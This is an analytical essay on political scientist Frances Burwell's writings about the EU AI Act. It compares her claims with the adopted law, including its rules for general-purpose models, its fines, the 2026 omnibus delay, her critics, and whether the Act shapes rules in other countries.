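# Frances Burwell on the EU AI Act and Its Consequences for the United States

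## The AI Act and Burwell's writing about it

Frances G. Burwell is a political scientist who studies the European Union and its relations with the United States. Since 2020 she has written several times about the AI Act, which governs the sale and use of artificial intelligence in the EU, and about the plans that led to it. The Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a short list of uses, sets detailed requirements for others, and places few duties on the many that remain. It also applies to companies outside Europe that serve the European market. Because many of the most capable AI models come from American companies, the law also matters to the United States.

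Burwell's Atlantic Council biography lists her as a distinguished fellow at the Europe Center of the Atlantic Council, a think tank that promotes American engagement abroad, and as a senior director at McLarty Associates, a consultancy. McLarty Associates' *Frances G. Burwell* gives her a higher title, managing director and head of research, and describes her work there as advising clients on the EU and US-EU relations. She was the Atlantic Council's vice president for the European Union until January 2017. Before joining the think tank, she ran a centre for security studies at the University of Maryland, where she earned her doctorate. She also sits on the advisory board of Allied for Startups, an advocacy network for young technology companies.

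Burwell directs the Atlantic Council's Transatlantic Digital Marketplace Initiative, which recommends ways for the United States and Europe to cooperate on digital policy and narrow their differences. Because of that job, her work on the Act focuses on how it will affect trade and the transatlantic alliance. She usually writes for officials who can still influence those effects, and she offers little legal commentary or technical assessment of AI risk.

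Burwell's affiliations also matter when weighing her conclusions. The 2022 report *Digital Sovereignty in Practice*, by Burwell and Propp, ends with thanks from the Europe Center to its sponsors, "including Google and Amazon Web Services". Both companies sell cloud services in Europe, and Google also develops AI models that fall under the Act. According to the same acknowledgement, the think tank's partners are not responsible for the content, and the centre maintains a strict policy of intellectual independence. Nothing in the report shows that a sponsor shaped a conclusion, but its harshest criticism is of European plans for cloud certification and industrial data, which threatened the business of American cloud providers, including the two sponsors. The passage on the AI Act is milder and mostly descriptive.

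### Seven texts, 2020 to 2026

Burwell wrote three of the seven texts below with Kenneth Propp, a former legal counsellor at the US Mission to the EU who teaches EU law at Georgetown University. The judgements in those three texts are his as well as hers.

- June 2020: *The European Union and the Search for Digital Sovereignty*, with Propp, dealt with the EU's loosely defined aim of depending less on foreign technology companies and setting its own digital rules. As Burwell and Propp later summarised it, the report warned of the effect on transatlantic relations but cautioned that many of the coming rules were still unclear.
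- December 2020: the Atlantic Council's *Engaging Europe* (2020), which Burwell wrote alone for the incoming Biden administration, noted that the European Commission's white paper on AI raised the possibility of import barriers for high-risk products, and it urged a transatlantic dialogue on AI.
- May 2021: Burwell (2021), in *Proposal for a US-EU Digital Council*, argued for a high-level forum on digital policy and briefly noted the Commission's AI proposal, then a few weeks old.
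- November 2022: *Digital Sovereignty in Practice*, with Propp, placed the draft Act among the EU's new laws on platforms, data and cloud services.
- April 2023: Burwell and Rodríguez (2023), in *The US-EU Trade and Technology Council*, asked whether that council, a forum that the EU and the United States set up in 2021 to coordinate policy, could still influence the Act.
- December 2023: Burwell, Brookie and colleagues, in *Experts react*, published separate signed comments on the political deal over the Act, and Burwell's treats the law as a marker for how democracies should handle AI.
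- January 2026: Burwell and Propp (2026), in *Digital sovereignty*, examined the EU's push for independence during the second Trump administration and touched on the Act mainly to report a proposed delay.

Burwell's coverage of the AI Act is uneven. She wrote about the Commission's plans before there was a draft, about the draft while the EU's legislators were working on it, and about the deal they struck. She described the April 2021 proposal but did not judge it. MacCarthy and Propp (2021), who were part of her circle, gave an early assessment in *Machines Learn That Brussels Writes the Rules* and found a nuanced structure with some surprising gaps, but their view should not be attributed to Burwell. Her most direct judgement of the law is her three-paragraph comment of December 2023. She wrote it within days of the deal, when, as another contributor pointed out, no public text of the Act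 existed.

None of the seven texts follows the Act through its formal adoption in 2024 or the first dates its duties applied, and none discusses its rules for general-purpose AI models. Leaving out those rules is a sizeable omission in work on transatlantic effects, because they fall most directly on the largest American developers.

### What the Act bans and what it requires

The Act places duties mainly on providers and deployers of AI systems. A provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. For example, a software company that sells a program for ranking job applicants is a provider, and an employer that buys and uses the program is a deployer.

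Article 5 bans practices that the legislators considered unacceptable whatever the safeguards. The banned practices include manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases, and inferring emotions at work or in schools except for medical or safety reasons. In 2022 Burwell and Propp expected the law to ban real-time facial recognition for surveillance. The final ban is narrower and covers police use of real-time biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for finding victims of certain crimes, preventing a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and finding suspects in listed serious offences.

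Most of the Act concerns high-risk systems, which a company may sell only if they meet set requirements. A system is high-risk if it is a product that already needs outside approval under EU safety law, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of such a product. It is also high-risk if it serves one of the uses listed in an annex, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and the courts. A provider can exempt a system in this second group by showing that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless the system profiles individuals.

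The provider of the program that ranks job applicants must run a risk-management process for as long as the product is in use, check the training data for relevance and likely bias, write technical documentation, and build in automatic logs. It must also design the program so that a person can oversee it and override its output, and ensure an appropriate level of accuracy and security. Before the program is sold or used in the EU, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets all these requirements. Providers do this check themselves for most of the listed uses, but an independent body assesses products that already need outside approval and some biometric systems. The provider signs a declaration, affixes the CE mark also found on European consumer goods, and registers the system in an EU database. The employer must assign competent people to oversee the program and tell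 workers that it is in use.

In a comment in the collection by Burwell and colleagues, Burwell summarizes these obligations in one sentence, writing that developers must disclose how they trained a system, be open with the people who use it, and give those affected a way to appeal and seek redress. The first two points broadly fit the final text, but the third needs correcting. The Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer, and anyone may complain to a national authority, but the developer has no duty to run an appeals process.

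The Act also sets lighter duties on transparency. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. Most AI systems in ordinary use, such as spam filters and video games, fall outside these categories. Their makers and users have few obligations beyond a general duty to ensure that staff understand the AI they work with.

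### General-purpose models and the compute threshold

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. The large language models behind chatbots are the typical example. The Commission's 2021 draft had no separate chapter on general-purpose models. The legislators added one during the negotiations, where these models were often called foundation models, but did not settle the issue until the final session.

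Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model enough information to meet their own duties, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

Heavier duties attach to models with systemic risk, the Act's label for the large-scale risks of the most capable models. The Act presumes such risk when the computation used to train a model exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, that is, ten trillion trillion elementary calculations. A common estimate for language models helps to give the figure a scale:

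training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or word fragments of its training text. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens takes about 0.96 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^25 threshold. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well over the threshold.

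The threshold measures the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do, and the Act allows for error in both directions. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities, and may change the threshold as technology develops. The provider of a model classified as posing systemic risk must test it, including with adversarial attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and tampering.

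### Fines and foreign companies

Burwell wrote in December 2023 that the Act carried "serious potential fines". The final text sets three ceilings on fines. Each ceiling has two amounts, and the higher one applies to large companies.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking most other duties, including those for high-risk systems and general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |
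| Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

In the first two rows, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could face a fine of up to €7 billion for a banned practice. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. National authorities enforce most of the Act, while the Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office.

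A company can fall under the Act wherever it is headquartered. The Act covers any provider that places a system or general-purpose model on the EU market, as well as foreign providers and deployers when people use a system's output in the EU. A Texas firm that screens applicants for a German employer is covered even if its software runs entirely on American servers. Foreign providers of high-risk systems and most foreign providers of general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU. The Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and those developed solely for scientific research.

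In 2022 Burwell and Propp wrote that goods and services incorporating AI would have to pass a conformity assessment on import. The final law requires this assessment only for high-risk systems, and the same requirement applies to European providers.

### From proposal to application

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament did so in June 2023. The three institutions then met in a trilogue, the closed negotiation that settles the text of an EU law. The last round took thirty-six hours over three days, according to one contributor to *Experts react*, and ended in agreement on 8 December 2023. Parliament and Council formally approved the Act in the spring of 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its provisions applying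 in stages.

| Date set in 2024 | Duties that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans; staff understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; high-risk systems in the listed uses; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk systems in regulated products; general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |

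On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed changing part of this calendar through its digital omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify several digital laws. Burwell and Propp report that it would cut requirements for smaller companies, streamline the reporting of cybersecurity incidents, amend EU data protection law, including on AI training, and delay the Act's high-risk requirements until the relevant guidance is available. Under the Commission's text, the duties for the listed uses would begin six months after it confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. Those for regulated products would begin twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028. Providers of generative systems already on the market would have until February 2027 to mark synthetic content.

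The Commission's proposed delay changes no one's duties until Parliament and Council adopt it, and Burwell and Propp, writing in January 2026, treat it only as a proposal. The bans and the duties for new general-purpose models applied before the Commission proposed the package, and they still apply in December 2026 whether or not it has been adopted. The duties for the listed high-risk uses have applied since 2 August 2026 unless an amending law took effect before that day. If one did, the provider of the hiring program can wait until December 2027 at the latest to complete the conformity assessment. Otherwise, the assessment is already due.

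## Burwell's case for the Act's design, and its critics

Burwell's December 2023 comment defends the AI Act on political grounds. She says governments are moving past codes of conduct and voluntary guidelines to rules that carry fines. She notes that the Act bans some uses of AI that infringe human rights and civil liberties, and puts duties on the developers of high-risk systems. Burwell concludes that the Act gives criteria for distinguishing between governments that protect citizens from abuses of AI while still using the technology and those that use AI to "bolster the power of the state". Her example of the latter is China, whose efforts at social scoring conflict with the Act's ban on the practice.

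Burwell describes the law as a "marker" for democracies. The word suggests both a boundary and a reference point, since she regards the Act as the first serious attempt to regulate AI. She had already drawn that boundary in 2022, when she and Propp placed the "true dividing line in the global digital economy" between democracies and governments that use technology to watch and restrict their opponents. They also complained that EU rules made little distinction between companies from allied countries and companies from authoritarian ones. The AI Act does not resolve that complaint. It distinguishes between uses of AI regardless of where the provider comes from, so an American and a Chinese provider of the same hiring program have the same duties.

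The first step of the argument is sound but incomplete. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most initiatives around the world consist of ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules. But China's binding measures on generative AI services took effect in August 2023, four months before the EU deal. Binding rules alone therefore do not distinguish democracies from authoritarian states, and Burwell's case has to rest on what the rules forbid.

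Her main example, social scoring, partly supports her argument. The Commission's draft banned it only for public authorities, but the final Act also bans it for companies, so the ban does more than limit state power. It applies only when a score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harmful treatment in an unrelated context. It also has no effect on how the Chinese government scores people in China. The adopted text published by the Council of the EU lists improving the internal market as the law's first purpose and includes democracy among the values to protect. The Act does express a democratic preference, but most of it is product regulation, which a non-democratic government could copy without accepting that preference.

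### Her account and the adopted law

Burwell's descriptions of the Act are broadly right but simplified. In their 2022 report, Burwell and Propp divide AI into high-risk and limited-risk systems, put most applications in the second group, and expect a few bans. But "limited risk" usually refers only to systems with transparency duties, and most applications fall below that level. The Commission's 2021 draft already made this distinction, so later amendments do not explain the simplification. The adopted law also has separate rules for general-purpose models, which fit neither of the report's two groups.

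Burwell was right about recommender systems, the programs that choose what social media users see. Parliament's June 2023 position had listed those of the largest platforms as high-risk, but she noted in December that the deal left them out, which she considered a relief for American companies. The final annex does not list them either, but it does include systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour, so a recommender built for that purpose could still qualify as high-risk. Platforms also have duties under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. Rose Jackson of the Atlantic Council points out in the collection by Burwell and colleagues that this law already applied to social media algorithms.

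Burwell states that developers of high-risk systems must give details on training, but the Act limits who receives them. Authorities get the technical documentation on request, and deployers get instructions for use. The public sees little of either, because only providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of training content.

Burwell's promise of "appeal and redress" is the least accurate part of her case. Under the provision reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), an applicant whom an employer rejects after using a ranking program has a right to an explanation of the program's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal effects or affect the applicant in a similarly significant way, and the applicant must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The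 right covers the listed high-risk uses except critical infrastructure. *Article 86, EU AI Act* shows that the right is also subject to exceptions in EU or national law, and applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

Neither an explanation nor her right to complain to a national authority reverses the rejection. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* gives the wording in force since July 2026, which requires authorities to take complaints into account in their surveillance work but does not entitle her to a new decision or compensation. For those she would have to rely on other law, such as EU data protection rules on automated decisions or national employment law. The European consumer organisation BEUC treats an explanation as the minimum that people need to seek redress, and its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) asks for guidelines that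 connect explanations to the right to complain. Burwell's phrase is closer to what such groups would like the Act to secure than to what it grants.

### How foundation models entered the Act

Burwell's December 2023 comment does not mention foundation models, although Propp, in the same collection, names them as one of the last two issues the negotiators settled.

The Commission's 2021 draft ranked an AI system by its intended use. A program that screened job applicants was high-risk because of the screening, whatever technique it used. This approach suits products with a single purpose, but general-purpose models have many uses. According to *General purpose AI models and measures in support of innovation* (2024), an analysis by the law firm CMS, risk still depended on intended use when the Council discussed the proposal on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. CMS attributes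 the legislators' change of approach to the success of generative AI. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, explains that the risk of a general-purpose model depends on context, so no single risk category fits.

Parliament proposed duties for foundation models in June 2023, and by October the negotiators were considering several tiers. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) warned against overlapping layers of obligations and thresholds that might measure risk badly. It also asked the legislators to reject a planned tier for general-purpose systems "at scale". In late November, a group of technology associations complained in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023) that the proposals had diverging and unclear definitions.

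The most serious resistance came from France, Germany and Italy. In the collection by Burwell and colleagues, Nicole Lawler of the Atlantic Council's Europe Center recounts that the three governments lobbied before the final round of negotiations to remove the obligations on foundation models because they feared for their own start-ups. If they had succeeded, the Act would have regulated a hiring program built on a language model but put no binding duties on the company that trained the model.

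The compromise kept binding duties but reserved the heavier ones for the most capable models. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024), from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), finds that most of the requirements are disclosures to authorities or to companies that build on a model. Providers may rely on codes of practice to show that they comply. As Google had wanted, the final text has no separate tier for systems at scale, but it uses a compute threshold despite Google's doubts about such measures.

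The argument continued after the deal. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* reports that the member states' ambassadors approved the text only after weighing whether to reopen negotiations. Parliament voted for it on 13 March 2024.

After the Act's adoption, Burwell (2024) addressed generative AI in *Looking ahead to the next chapter of US-EU digital collaboration*, an essay written for the next American administration and European Commission. She writes that ChatGPT reached the market as the Act was nearing completion, and that legislators "hastily added" a few provisions, especially to ensure that the law treated generative AI as high risk.

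Under the Act, however, a chatbot is a high-risk system only if it serves a high-risk use, such as ranking applicants. The model underneath it falls under the separate chapter on general-purpose models. Systemic risk is a different category with different duties, and it requires no CE mark, for example. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act: From "High" to "Systemic" Risk*, an analysis of the December 2023 deal, asks whether the new rules depart from the Act's original risk-based approach. Burwell's account leaves out that question because it fits generative AI into the old scheme.

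Burwell also compresses the timeline. ChatGPT appeared before Parliament had adopted its position and a year before the political deal. The legislators had months to work on the rules for AI models, though they settled them only in the final session.

### Police and national security

The objection most relevant to Burwell's argument about democracies came from her colleague Konstantinos Komaitis, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, who argued in the collection by Burwell and colleagues that the deal's exceptions could allow mass surveillance. The ban on inferring emotions covers workplaces and schools but leaves police free to use the technology. Police also have exemptions from the limits on biometric systems, and member states can invoke national security. Seventy civil society groups and thirty-four experts had urged the negotiators not to trade away citizens' rights. Like Burwell, Komaitis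 expected people to compare the law with China's approach, and he saw this as a reason to make the safeguards stricter.

The final text supports much of his description. Police may use emotion recognition if the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk uses. Live facial recognition in public places needs prior approval from a court or an independent authority, except in urgent cases. That is a real safeguard, but the Act does not cover systems used solely for national security. Propp noted in his own comment that the list of permitted police uses appeared close to the Commission's original one, despite resistance from civil libertarians in Parliament. More than two years later, *Enforcement spotlight spring 2026* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, still found the outlook on national security unpromising.

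Burwell's comment does not reply to Komaitis, but a likely reply can be drawn from the 2022 report. In it, Burwell and Propp acknowledge that authoritarian governments sometimes cite EU rules to justify their own, but argue that the motives differ and that European rules do not give governments privileged access to technology and data. This answer is less convincing for future governments than for those that negotiated the Act, since a later government with different motives would inherit the same exceptions. Komaitis has the stronger case here. The Act distinguishes democratic from authoritarian uses of AI most clearly in workplaces, schools and commerce, and least clearly in policing and state security, which matter most to Burwell's contrast with China.

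### Enforcement and delay

Lawler accepted most of Burwell's case but doubted that the EU would implement the Act properly. She warned that member states could enforce it weakly to protect their own interests, and that a tight EU budget could leave the new AI Office short of staff. She pointed to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which millions of smaller firms reportedly still did not follow years after it took effect. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, raised a similar doubt about the rules for general-purpose AI models. They saw a significant shift towards regulating ahead of events, but questioned whether authorities could enforce the Act and whether it would keep up with the technology.

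Burwell conceded in 2023 that many questions about implementation remained, and by October 2024 saw few signs of "back-tracking" on the EU's new digital laws, including the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties. The legislators agreed, and on 8 July 2026 they adopted the AI part of the digital omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation postpones those duties and entered into force on 27 July. That was six days before the duties for the listed uses would have begun, so the provider of the hiring program did not have to complete its conformity assessment in August.

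Lawler had worried about neglect by the authorities, whereas the EU openly changed the law to delay the duties on high-risk systems. The effect on Burwell's argument is similar, though, because those duties are half of what she praised, and most of them do not yet bind anyone. The EU has, however, strengthened other parts of the law. The bans remain, and the omnibus adds prohibitions on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* also lists new enforcement powers for the AI Office.

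### Haste and the burden on innovation

Other critics say that the legislators wrote too much, too fast. Google warned in a 2023 paper that hasty changes without proper assessment could miss their aims. Gabriele Mazzini, who drafted the proposal at the Commission, later also criticized the final text as rushed and a burden on innovation. Burwell herself has described the provisions on generative AI as hasty.

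Burwell responds more fully to the criticism about regulatory burden. In 2024 she wrote that competitiveness means keeping compliance from imposing "prohibitive burdens", especially on innovative start-ups, rather than having no regulation. She allowed that regulation may have held back European technology companies. In 2026 Burwell and Propp called overregulation the most popular explanation for Europe's failure to produce large technology firms, but they also cited scarce capital, strict bankruptcy laws and a culture that fears failure. They added that Europe already depended on foreign technology companies in 2018, before most of its digital laws existed. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, which draws on a study tour, likewise found obstacles to European AI that go far beyond regulation.

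Europe's lag predates the AI Act, so the Act was not its original cause, but it could still make the lag worse. EU institutions came to accept part of the complaint. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Commission proposed the amendments to address implementation problems and reduce burdens identified after the Act took effect. The adopted version simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies, which is close to the test Burwell set in 2024.

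Loosening the rules also has critics. Even before the omnibus, Csernatoni (2025) argued in *The EU's AI Power Play* that Europe's deregulatory turn could erode democratic oversight and the EU's credibility in setting norms. She instead recommended more investment and European digital infrastructure, along with rules for AI that has both civilian and military uses. Her warning complicates Burwell's position. The Act could ease paperwork for start-ups and still serve as a marker for democracies, but if the high-risk duties were repeatedly delayed, it would serve that role mainly through a short list of bans.

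## Whether the Act sets rules for other countries

Burwell's hope that the AI Act will serve as a marker for democracies depends on what companies and governments outside the EU do. EU influence of this kind is commonly called the Brussels effect, a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined in 2012. Lawyers call it a de facto effect when a firm that must follow an EU rule in Europe follows it everywhere, because one product is cheaper than two. The effect is de jure when a foreign legislature writes a similar rule into its own law. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one, since companies that have already adapted to EU rules have a reason to oppose different ones at home.

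### The privacy precedent

Burwell and Propp rely on the example of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In *The European Union and the Search for Digital Sovereignty* (Atlantic Council, 2020), they wrote that many global companies had applied the GDPR to all their operations rather than abandon the European market. In 2022 they called it the "de facto international standard" for personal data, observed by major companies and adopted by other governments.

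The claim about governments is well supported. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, lists California's 2018 privacy act and Brazil's 2020 data protection law among the laws the GDPR inspired. The claim about companies is too strong. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared 525 popular websites as visitors from different countries see them. Only 28% showed cookie banners everywhere, while many showed them mainly to visitors in the EU. Visits from Germany and Spain set off 50.5% fewer connections to trackers than visits from outside the EU. Cookie banners are only one visible part of privacy law, but they show that companies keep a European version when they can easily tell customers apart.

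Bradford's theory allows for this. As Crum summarises it, the effect needs a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, and producers who cannot easily take their business elsewhere. It also needs products that are costly to make in separate European and non-European versions, which Bradford calls non-divisibility. In her 2023 book *Digital Empires*, Bradford suggested that AI might be the next area where the effect appears. She wrote before legislators had settled the Act's final text, and much of the later disagreement is about whether AI products are non-divisible.

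### What Burwell and Propp expected

The AI passage in the 2020 brief is about the Commission's white paper, which came out a year before the draft Act. Burwell and Propp described the Commission's plan to identify high-risk sectors and uses of AI, and to test those systems for safety, fairness and data protection before release. They called this approach "nuanced and modest" but warned that much would depend on the legislative process. The warning was sensible, because the final law covers far more than the white paper sketched, including general-purpose models.

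In the same Atlantic Council brief, they asked whether the United States and the EU would set global digital norms together, or whether the digital world would divide into European, American and Chinese spheres. They thought China would benefit most from a transatlantic split.

By 2022 Burwell and Propp had a mixed view of whether the Act would set rules for other countries. They wrote that the EU clearly intended it to push other jurisdictions towards its standards for trustworthy AI, and they thought the EU had the means to succeed. It has a market of 450 million people and had shown that it would make foreigners choose between meeting its standards and losing access to that market.

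But they warned that EU rules were increasingly likely to clash with those of other governments, even friendly ones, and that international trade in goods and services containing AI could become much harder. If every government acted as the EU did, they argued, the digital world would quickly split into blocs, possibly with the United States and the EU in different ones.

The two expectations partly contradict each other. If every ally copied the Act, few rules would conflict with it. If allies chose lighter rules, a company could usually comply with all of them by meeting the European ones, at some expense. The rules would conflict only if they made incompatible demands, for example if two governments insisted on different measures of bias for the same system. Burwell and Propp gave examples of rival frameworks for data transfers, but none for AI.

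### One hiring program or two

Suppose an American company sells software that ranks job applicants, and some of its customers are European employers. Once the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply, the software it sells in Europe must pass a conformity assessment. The company can then meet the same requirements in the software it sells everywhere or keep a separate European version.

The cost of the European assessment does not affect this choice, because the company pays it either way. Two other costs decide the matter:

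- E, the cost of extending the EU requirements to customers elsewhere, minus any benefit, such as customers who trust the product more
- D, the cost of developing and maintaining two versions

One global version is cheaper when extending a requirement outside Europe costs less than maintaining two versions. This can vary by requirement, as an example with invented figures shows. A company runs 40 ranking models, 30 of them for customers outside Europe. Automatic logging costs $2,000 per model a year, so extending it abroad costs $60,000, while keeping two versions of the code costs $100,000. The company will therefore log everywhere. Human oversight costs $50,000 per model, so extending it costs $1.5 million, while running two procedures costs $300,000. The company will therefore provide oversight only in Europe.

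The pattern follows Engler's analysis of the draft Act in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022). He expected developers of résumé-screening tools to apply the EU rules selectively, since they already build different models for different jobs and languages. Log-keeping might spread beyond the EU, but developers would often limit careful data cleaning, human oversight and quality management to their EU models. LinkedIn, by contrast, would find it difficult to separate a European model because its algorithms learn from a single worldwide network of users, and D is very high.

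Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, were more confident. They stressed "early forking", their term for when a requirement changes something basic at the start of development and the company must then maintain two sets of technology. They thought a global effect was particularly likely for medical devices and some worker-management systems, and less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional.

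Both forecasts predate the final law, and nobody can yet check whether they hold for hiring software, because the EU has postponed the duties that apply to it. The rules for new general-purpose models already apply, but there is little evidence so far. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found "only faint traces" of the Act in providers' privacy documents, and only the French company Mistral cited it explicitly. But privacy policies are a poor measure of the Act's influence, since most of its duties for these models concern technical documentation and safety.

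Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, report two opposing views. One is that companies can comply with AI rules for Europe alone, which they could not do with the GDPR. The GDPR made them rebuild their data systems, whereas under AI rules they can sell the same trained model everywhere and give European customers fuller paperwork. The other view is that companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models would follow its safety measures worldwide, because the measures apply to the model itself and adapting them to each market would be expensive.

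These views are compatible. The Act is likely to have the most effect outside the EU where it changes how a company builds or tests a model, and the least where it requires documents. Its rules for the largest developers would therefore be the most likely source of a Brussels effect.

### Which governments followed

Few governments have copied the Act. In *Burying the Brussels Effect*, Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, found that most had taken a lighter approach.

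| Country | Response to the EU model | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Incorporating the Act into national law | Under way in 2025 |
| Peru | Laws that echo the EU's approach | First law July 2023 |
| Brazil | Bill that sorts AI by risk | Proposed 2023; Senate approval December 2024 |
| Chile | Bill close to the EU model | Sent to Congress May 2024 |
| South Korea | Binding law with lighter duties | Passed December 2024; in force January 2026 |
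| Canada | Bill similar to the Act | Introduced June 2022; lapsed January 2025 |
| Japan | Law to promote AI, without penalties | Passed May 2025 |
| Switzerland | No general AI law; targeted changes to existing laws | Decided February 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance for each sector | Policy set out in March 2023 |

Australia, New Zealand and Singapore have also preferred existing laws or flexible guidance. Norway is weak evidence of the EU's appeal, because it belongs to the European Economic Area and must adopt most single-market law in exchange for access. Peru is a better example of voluntary copying, but CEPA cites analysts who doubt that Peru has the oversight to enforce its rules. Critics cited in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) similarly warn that EU-style laws may not suit poorer countries' norms, economies or enforcement capacity.

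Countries that adapt the model can change it a great deal, as South Korea did. Its law uses the language of risk and transparency, but developers of "high-impact" systems only have to file a risk review with a ministry, and outside certification is optional. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000. For a large company, the maximum EU fine for breaking the high-risk duties is at least €15 million, about 700 times as much.

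A wider sample also shows that many AI rules are not legally binding. Schwab and colleagues examined rules relevant to general-purpose AI, as of July 2026, in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the EU. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. More binding rules may follow, since Brazil and Chile were still legislating, and Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties for providers in the sample.

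Burwell and Propp were right that the Act would influence other governments, but so far it has mostly influenced their vocabulary and categories. The clash among allies that they feared has not yet happened in the form they described, mainly because most allies have asked for less than the EU rather than for something contradictory. A hiring company that meets the Act's requirements will have to undo little of that work to comply with Korean or Japanese law.

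The three spheres described in the 2020 brief have not formed neatly either. *Digital Empires* also describes three models, driven by the market in the United States, the state in China and individual rights in the EU. Bradford expects them to coexist, with the European model prevailing over the American one among democracies. But at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China and all the EU's members supported a joint statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. South Korea and Japan have borrowed from more than one model.

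### Why AI may differ from privacy

Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford University, gives a political explanation in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2025 chapter for the European Liberal Forum. He argues that the effect is passive because it relies on foreign companies wanting access to the European market. That worked for online services, which a few American companies dominated. In AI, many governments want successful domestic start-ups and domestic models trained on their own languages, while the United States and China compete through subsidies and export controls. Europe has less influence in such a contest because it struggles to agree on a single industrial policy.

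Mok's account helps explain why South Korea paired its law with tax breaks and research funds. It is less convincing as a general rule, because a country can want its own AI industry and still copy European safeguards, as Brazil's Senate voted to do. The EU's own doubts may matter as much. Csernatoni notes that the EU shelved a planned directive on AI liability, and other governments have less reason to copy rules that the EU is cutting back.

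Crum questions the idea of a single rule-setter. He prefers experimentalist governance, a theory developed by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, in which governments face a common problem without knowing which measures work. Each tries its own, watches the others and copies what succeeds. Crum argues that AI fits this description because its risks are so uncertain, and because customers can replace one AI application with another more easily than they can leave a social network. Other legislatures also cannot easily copy the Act because it still leaves much open. It delegates technical standards to other bodies, and it regulates uses and general-purpose models through two separate systems, either of which may prove more effective.

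Crum's theory fits the record of 2023 to 2026 better than Bradford's, because governments have borrowed selectively from the Act and the EU has revised it. But he argued from the market and the text before most of the duties applied, and his point about replaceable applications is weaker for the few companies that build the most capable models. Experimentalist governance also depends on governments wanting to learn from one another. The second Trump administration has shown little interest in that, and Crum notes that American pressure has reduced the Act's reach.

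### Joint rules as the remedy

Burwell and Propp wanted democracies to write more of the rules together. They first proposed that if the EU sorted AI by risk, it should agree with its partners on common definitions, or at least on how to determine the level of risk. They also wanted the United States and the EU to work together in international standards bodies, where both had become less engaged and China could gain influence. They saw the Trade and Technology Council as the place to start.

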